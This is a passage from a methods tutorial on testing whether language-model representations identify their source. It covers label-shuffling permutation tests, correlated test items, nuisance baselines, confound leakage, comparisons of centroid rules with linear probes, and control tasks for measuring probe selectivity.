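Whitening needs particular care because a covariance matrix has so many entries. Hai and Li simulated two classes with no difference between them, using 300 examples in 768 dimensions. The usual estimate of the distance between the whitened means was 3.24, and a real distance of that size would give an AUC of 0.99. When they estimated the difference between the means separately on two halves of the data and multiplied the two estimates, independent errors tended to cancel and the estimated distance fell to 0.50.

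### Shuffling labels within the design

A permutation test repeats the analysis many times with shuffled labels and counts how often the score is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffled scores equal or exceed the real score, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Each added 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels have no connection with the representations, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top five.

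*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the added ones produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, a researcher who accepts any plain proportion of 0.05 or less would accept 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, of chance results. The error matters most when there are many tests. If a geneticist runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will have a proportion of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. The same applies to a search over many layers and pairs of sources. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when all the shuffles are distinct and none reproduces the original labelling. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large.

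The shuffle has to preserve everything about the design except the link being tested. In a crossed design, the researcher shuffles the prefix labels separately among the states for each question, so every question still occurs once with every label. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* applies this principle to neural recordings. If the experiment is balanced for reward, for example, the researchers shuffle the labels separately within correct and incorrect trials.

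Items that share a label because they come from one recording or conversation should still share one after the shuffle. White and Power's test exposed the faulty split only because they relabelled whole clips. Relabelling single seconds would have removed the benefit of similarity within clips, which had inflated the real score, and 90.9 per cent would have looked like a strong result. For long runs of identical labels, another option is to shift the whole label sequence by a random amount, as in *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

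Shuffling also gives the right chance level when chance isn't one divided by the number of sources. Li, Qiu and Xu used questions with two to five possible answers. Matching the hidden states to the wrong questions lowered a probe's accuracy from 86.25 to 33.75 per cent, close to the 32.65 per cent expected from guessing. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), shuffling the labels of whole sequences gave an accuracy of about 24 per cent on a nested-bracket task, the accuracy achievable from position in the sequence alone.

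Every shuffle should repeat the complete analysis, including any selection. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* re-ranks the brain regions, reselects the best ones and retrains the classifier in each of 1,000 shuffles. The shuffled scores then benefit from selection as much as the real one does. This keeps the p-value valid, but the accuracy itself is still too high if the selection used test items.

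A low p-value shows that the labels and representations are related, but not why. If each speaker used a different microphone, shuffling the speaker labels also breaks the labels' link to the microphones, so the real score is higher than the shuffled scores even if the voices are indistinguishable.

### Dependent test items

Many test items may contain little independent evidence. Suppose there are ten sources and 200 tests, and the rule is right in 30 of them, or 15 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent. For independent tests, the standard error at chance is

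√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021

so the result is 2.4 standard errors above chance. Luck would produce a result that high only about once in 100 tries.

Now suppose the 200 tests are ten replies to each of 20 questions, and each question was put to only one source. Replies to the same question resemble each other, so the rule tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong. In the extreme case, 30 correct answers would mean success on three questions, when chance predicts two. If the correlation between results for the same question is ρ and there are m tests per question, the variance of the accuracy is larger by a factor of

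1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is 5.5, so the 200 tests give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.050, which puts the result 1.0 standard error above chance. A result at least this high would occur by luck about one time in six.

Sampling more replies to the same 20 questions would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, 15 per cent accuracy would still be only 1.05 standard errors above chance. With ten replies to each of 110 questions, it would again be 2.4 standard errors above chance.

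The researcher can account for the correlation without knowing it in advance by computing the accuracy for each question and dividing the standard deviation of the 20 accuracies by √20 to get the standard error. Shuffling the labels of whole questions also accounts for the correlation.

In a crossed design, dependence can also make accuracy vary less. If each question follows all ten prefixes once and pulls all ten states towards the same centroid, the rule is right exactly once per question, so accuracy is always 10 per cent.

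Repeated splits of the same data aren't independent either. Hai and Li generated datasets with no signal and averaged the AUC over five different splits of each. When they treated the five results as independent, their test gave false alarms 22 to 37 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Treating the five as a single result still gave too many false alarms, because the classifiers in cross-validation share training data. In nearly all their simulations, this overlap made the AUC vary 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the standard formula predicts, so they multiplied the formula's standard error by 1.4.

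### Baselines from nuisance features

A nuisance baseline predicts the source from features the claim should not depend on, using the same labels and the same split. For prefix centroids, these features include the number of tokens, the position of the recorded token and the words of the text.

The length of the representation vector is also worth including as a control, even for cosine rules, because centring can turn a difference in length into a difference in direction.

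Di Cicco's study compares a linear probe with such a baseline, the number of tokens in the prompt. The probe had an AUC of 0.881 for predicting from the hidden states whether the code would pass. The token count had an AUC of 0.657, perhaps because longer prompts describe harder tasks. To remove the effect of prompt length from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each coordinate to the token count, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the line's prediction (residualisation). The probe's AUC then fell to 0.842.

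Residualisation removes anything that rises or falls in line with length, including any real information about difficulty, so the drop in AUC from 0.881 to 0.842 doesn't measure how much the original result depended on length. A comparison with length alone is more informative. Di Cicco also tried three nonlinear classifiers on the token count, and none did better than 0.657, so length by itself is very unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.842.

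The wording of the task might explain more of the result, and Di Cicco didn't test a baseline for that. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares a probe with four baselines that use only the question. One used its words and another used numerical features of the text. The other two added the subject area and the expected difficulty. When predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe's accuracy exceeded that of the strongest baseline by at most 3.0 points, which is within the variation between test folds. When predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the margin was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. The margin for Llama is also within the variation between folds.

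Small margins of this kind tend to be slightly too high. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, so the probe had more chances to score well by luck.

When hidden states come from different positions in a text, a claim of identification needs a control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by estimating position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in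 Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What linear removal can miss

Residualisation removes only linear relationships. Suppose source A's prompts have 100 or 300 tokens, equally often, and source B's all have 200. A coordinate that is 1 for prompts of 100 or 300 tokens and 0 for prompts of 200 identifies the source perfectly, even though it depends only on length. The best straight-line fit of this coordinate to length is flat, so subtracting it leaves the difference between the sources intact. A linear baseline on token count would also miss this relationship, because both sources average 200 tokens. A decision tree would find it, because it can split the lengths into ranges.

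The removal also covers only the features that the researcher thought of. After correcting for token count, differences in vocabulary or topic may remain.

Sometimes removing a confound even adds information about it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, tested the extreme case in which the "confound" is the label itself. On data about bank customers, removing it raised the AUC of a small decision tree from 0.75 to 0.98, although the removal should have left nothing that a classifier could use. When they first shuffled every feature, which destroyed any real information, the AUC was 0.52 without the removal and 0.98 with it.

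The leak occurs because the correction uses each item's confound value. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other. Subtracting the group average turns the values into −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second. Each of these four values occurs in only one group, so any one of them is enough to identify the group, although the corrected features look almost identical to the originals.

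A nearest-centroid rule can't exploit this leak in the training data, because the correction gives both groups the same average. Hamdan and colleagues found the leak with nonlinear methods such as decision trees and neural networks. But scaling each vector to length 1 after the correction is also a nonlinear step, and it can make the averages differ again. Repeating the analysis with shuffled features is a useful check but isn't conclusive, because in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak appeared with the real features but not with the shuffled ones.

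Testing each link between the data, the confound and the label separately also helps. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* examines two confounds, sex and recruitment site. It predicts drinking from brain scans, each confound from the scans, and drinking from each confound, then repeats these tests after every method of correction. If the scans still predict the site after a correction and the site still predicts drinking, the site could still explain why the scans predict drinking.

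A better design has the model read identical text after each system prompt, as Nadaf did. The wording of the reply then can't explain the identification, so no regression is needed to correct for it.

### Comparing five rules

Once the split and baselines are in place, running several rules on the same data helps explain the score. Five are usually enough: raw cosine, centred cosine, Euclidean distance to the centroids, whitened centroids and a linear probe. Euclidean distance doesn't need a separate centred version because subtracting the same mean from all vectors doesn't change their distances. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results and what to check next.

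| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All five do about equally well | The separation doesn't depend on the rule | Nuisance baselines |
| Centred cosine well above raw cosine | Sources differ along the shared offset, or their centroids lie at unequal distances from the mean | Vector length as a baseline |
| Centred cosine below raw cosine | The mean comes from unsuitable data, or some centroids lie very close to it | A different mean; errors for each source |
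| Euclidean above centred cosine | Distance from the mean helps to identify the source | Token count and other causes of vector length |
| Centred cosine above Euclidean | Vector length varies for reasons unrelated to the source | Equal numbers of examples per source |
| Whitened centroids and probe well above the other rules | Strong directions unrelated to the source dominate the distances | Removal of top directions, with random directions as a control |
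| Whitened centroids below unwhitened ones | Too few examples to estimate the covariance | Stronger shrinkage |
| Probe above all centroid rules | The probe found weak but useful directions, or it used nuisance features | Control task; wording baseline |
| Probe below the centroid rules | Too few examples to train the probe | Stronger penalty against overfitting |
| All five near chance | No linear difference, or too few tests | Margin of error; nearest neighbours |

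In the study of characters in dialogue, the probe did far better than the unwhitened rules. A high score with whitening would have suggested that uneven variance explained the gap, while a low score would have suggested that the probe used weak directions that are hard to find without training on the labels.

The direction between two centroids can differ a lot from the one a probe learns. Kazei found an angle of 63° between them for refusals and wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. The line between the centroids lay almost entirely in the plane of the two directions of greatest variance, and the wrong answers were spread out along it. The probe used a direction along which the two groups overlapped less. Whitening the centroids should make their direction match the probe's if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, so a large remaining difference means that those assumptions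 fail or that the estimates are poor.

Small differences in accuracy between rules need the same care as small margins above chance. Since all the rules classify the same items, the researcher can compute the difference for each question and take the standard error of those differences.

A result near chance may only mean that the test was too small. With n₁ true and n₂ false cases that are independent, the standard deviation of the AUC at chance is

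√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

With 50 cases of each kind and no real difference between them, the AUC has a standard error of 0.058, so an AUC of 0.58 or higher would occur by chance about one time in twelve. A weak but real difference could also easily go undetected. Hai and Li recommend describing such a study as underpowered instead of concluding that the model lacks the information.

### Control tasks

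When a probe beats the centroids, the extra accuracy may come from memorisation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

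| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech, since it could have scored nearly as high by memorising words. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, didn't reliably help, but making the network much smaller did.

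Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The probe may have scored slightly higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had rated the most selective reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. If a representation clearly encodes which word it stands for, a simple rule may be enough to look up that word's random label.

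Centroids can also memorise in this way. Suppose 30 characters have five prompt wordings each, and the states after different wordings are perpendicular. A researcher assigns the 150 wordings at random to 30 made-up characters, five to each, and averages their states. Every state has a cosine of 1/√5 = 0.45 with its own centroid and 0 with the others, so the rule identifies the made-up characters perfectly, even when the questions are new. If the test wordings are held out of training, their states have a cosine of 0 with every centroid, and the rule performs at chance. A control task is therefore most useful when the same wordings, speakers or recordings have to appear in both training and testing.

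More flexible probes carry a greater risk of overstating the structure in a representation. Even a linear boundary can perfectly separate 100 points in 100 dimensions, whatever their labels, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, so a perfect training score in that case is not evidence of structure. A clean test set removes that error, but control tasks address a different one: given enough data, a large network can learn to compute the label from almost any representation that preserves the input. High accuracy then shows that the information is recoverable, but the probe may have done much of the computation.

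Failure of the centroid rule doesn't show that a representation lacks information about its source, because the rule keeps only one point per source. Suppose source A produces the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and source B produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both centroids are (0, 0), so cosine similarity to them is undefined. No linear probe can separate the sources either, because both pairs of points have the same midpoint. A small neural network can separate them perfectly, and so can a nearest-neighbour rule with several examples at each point.
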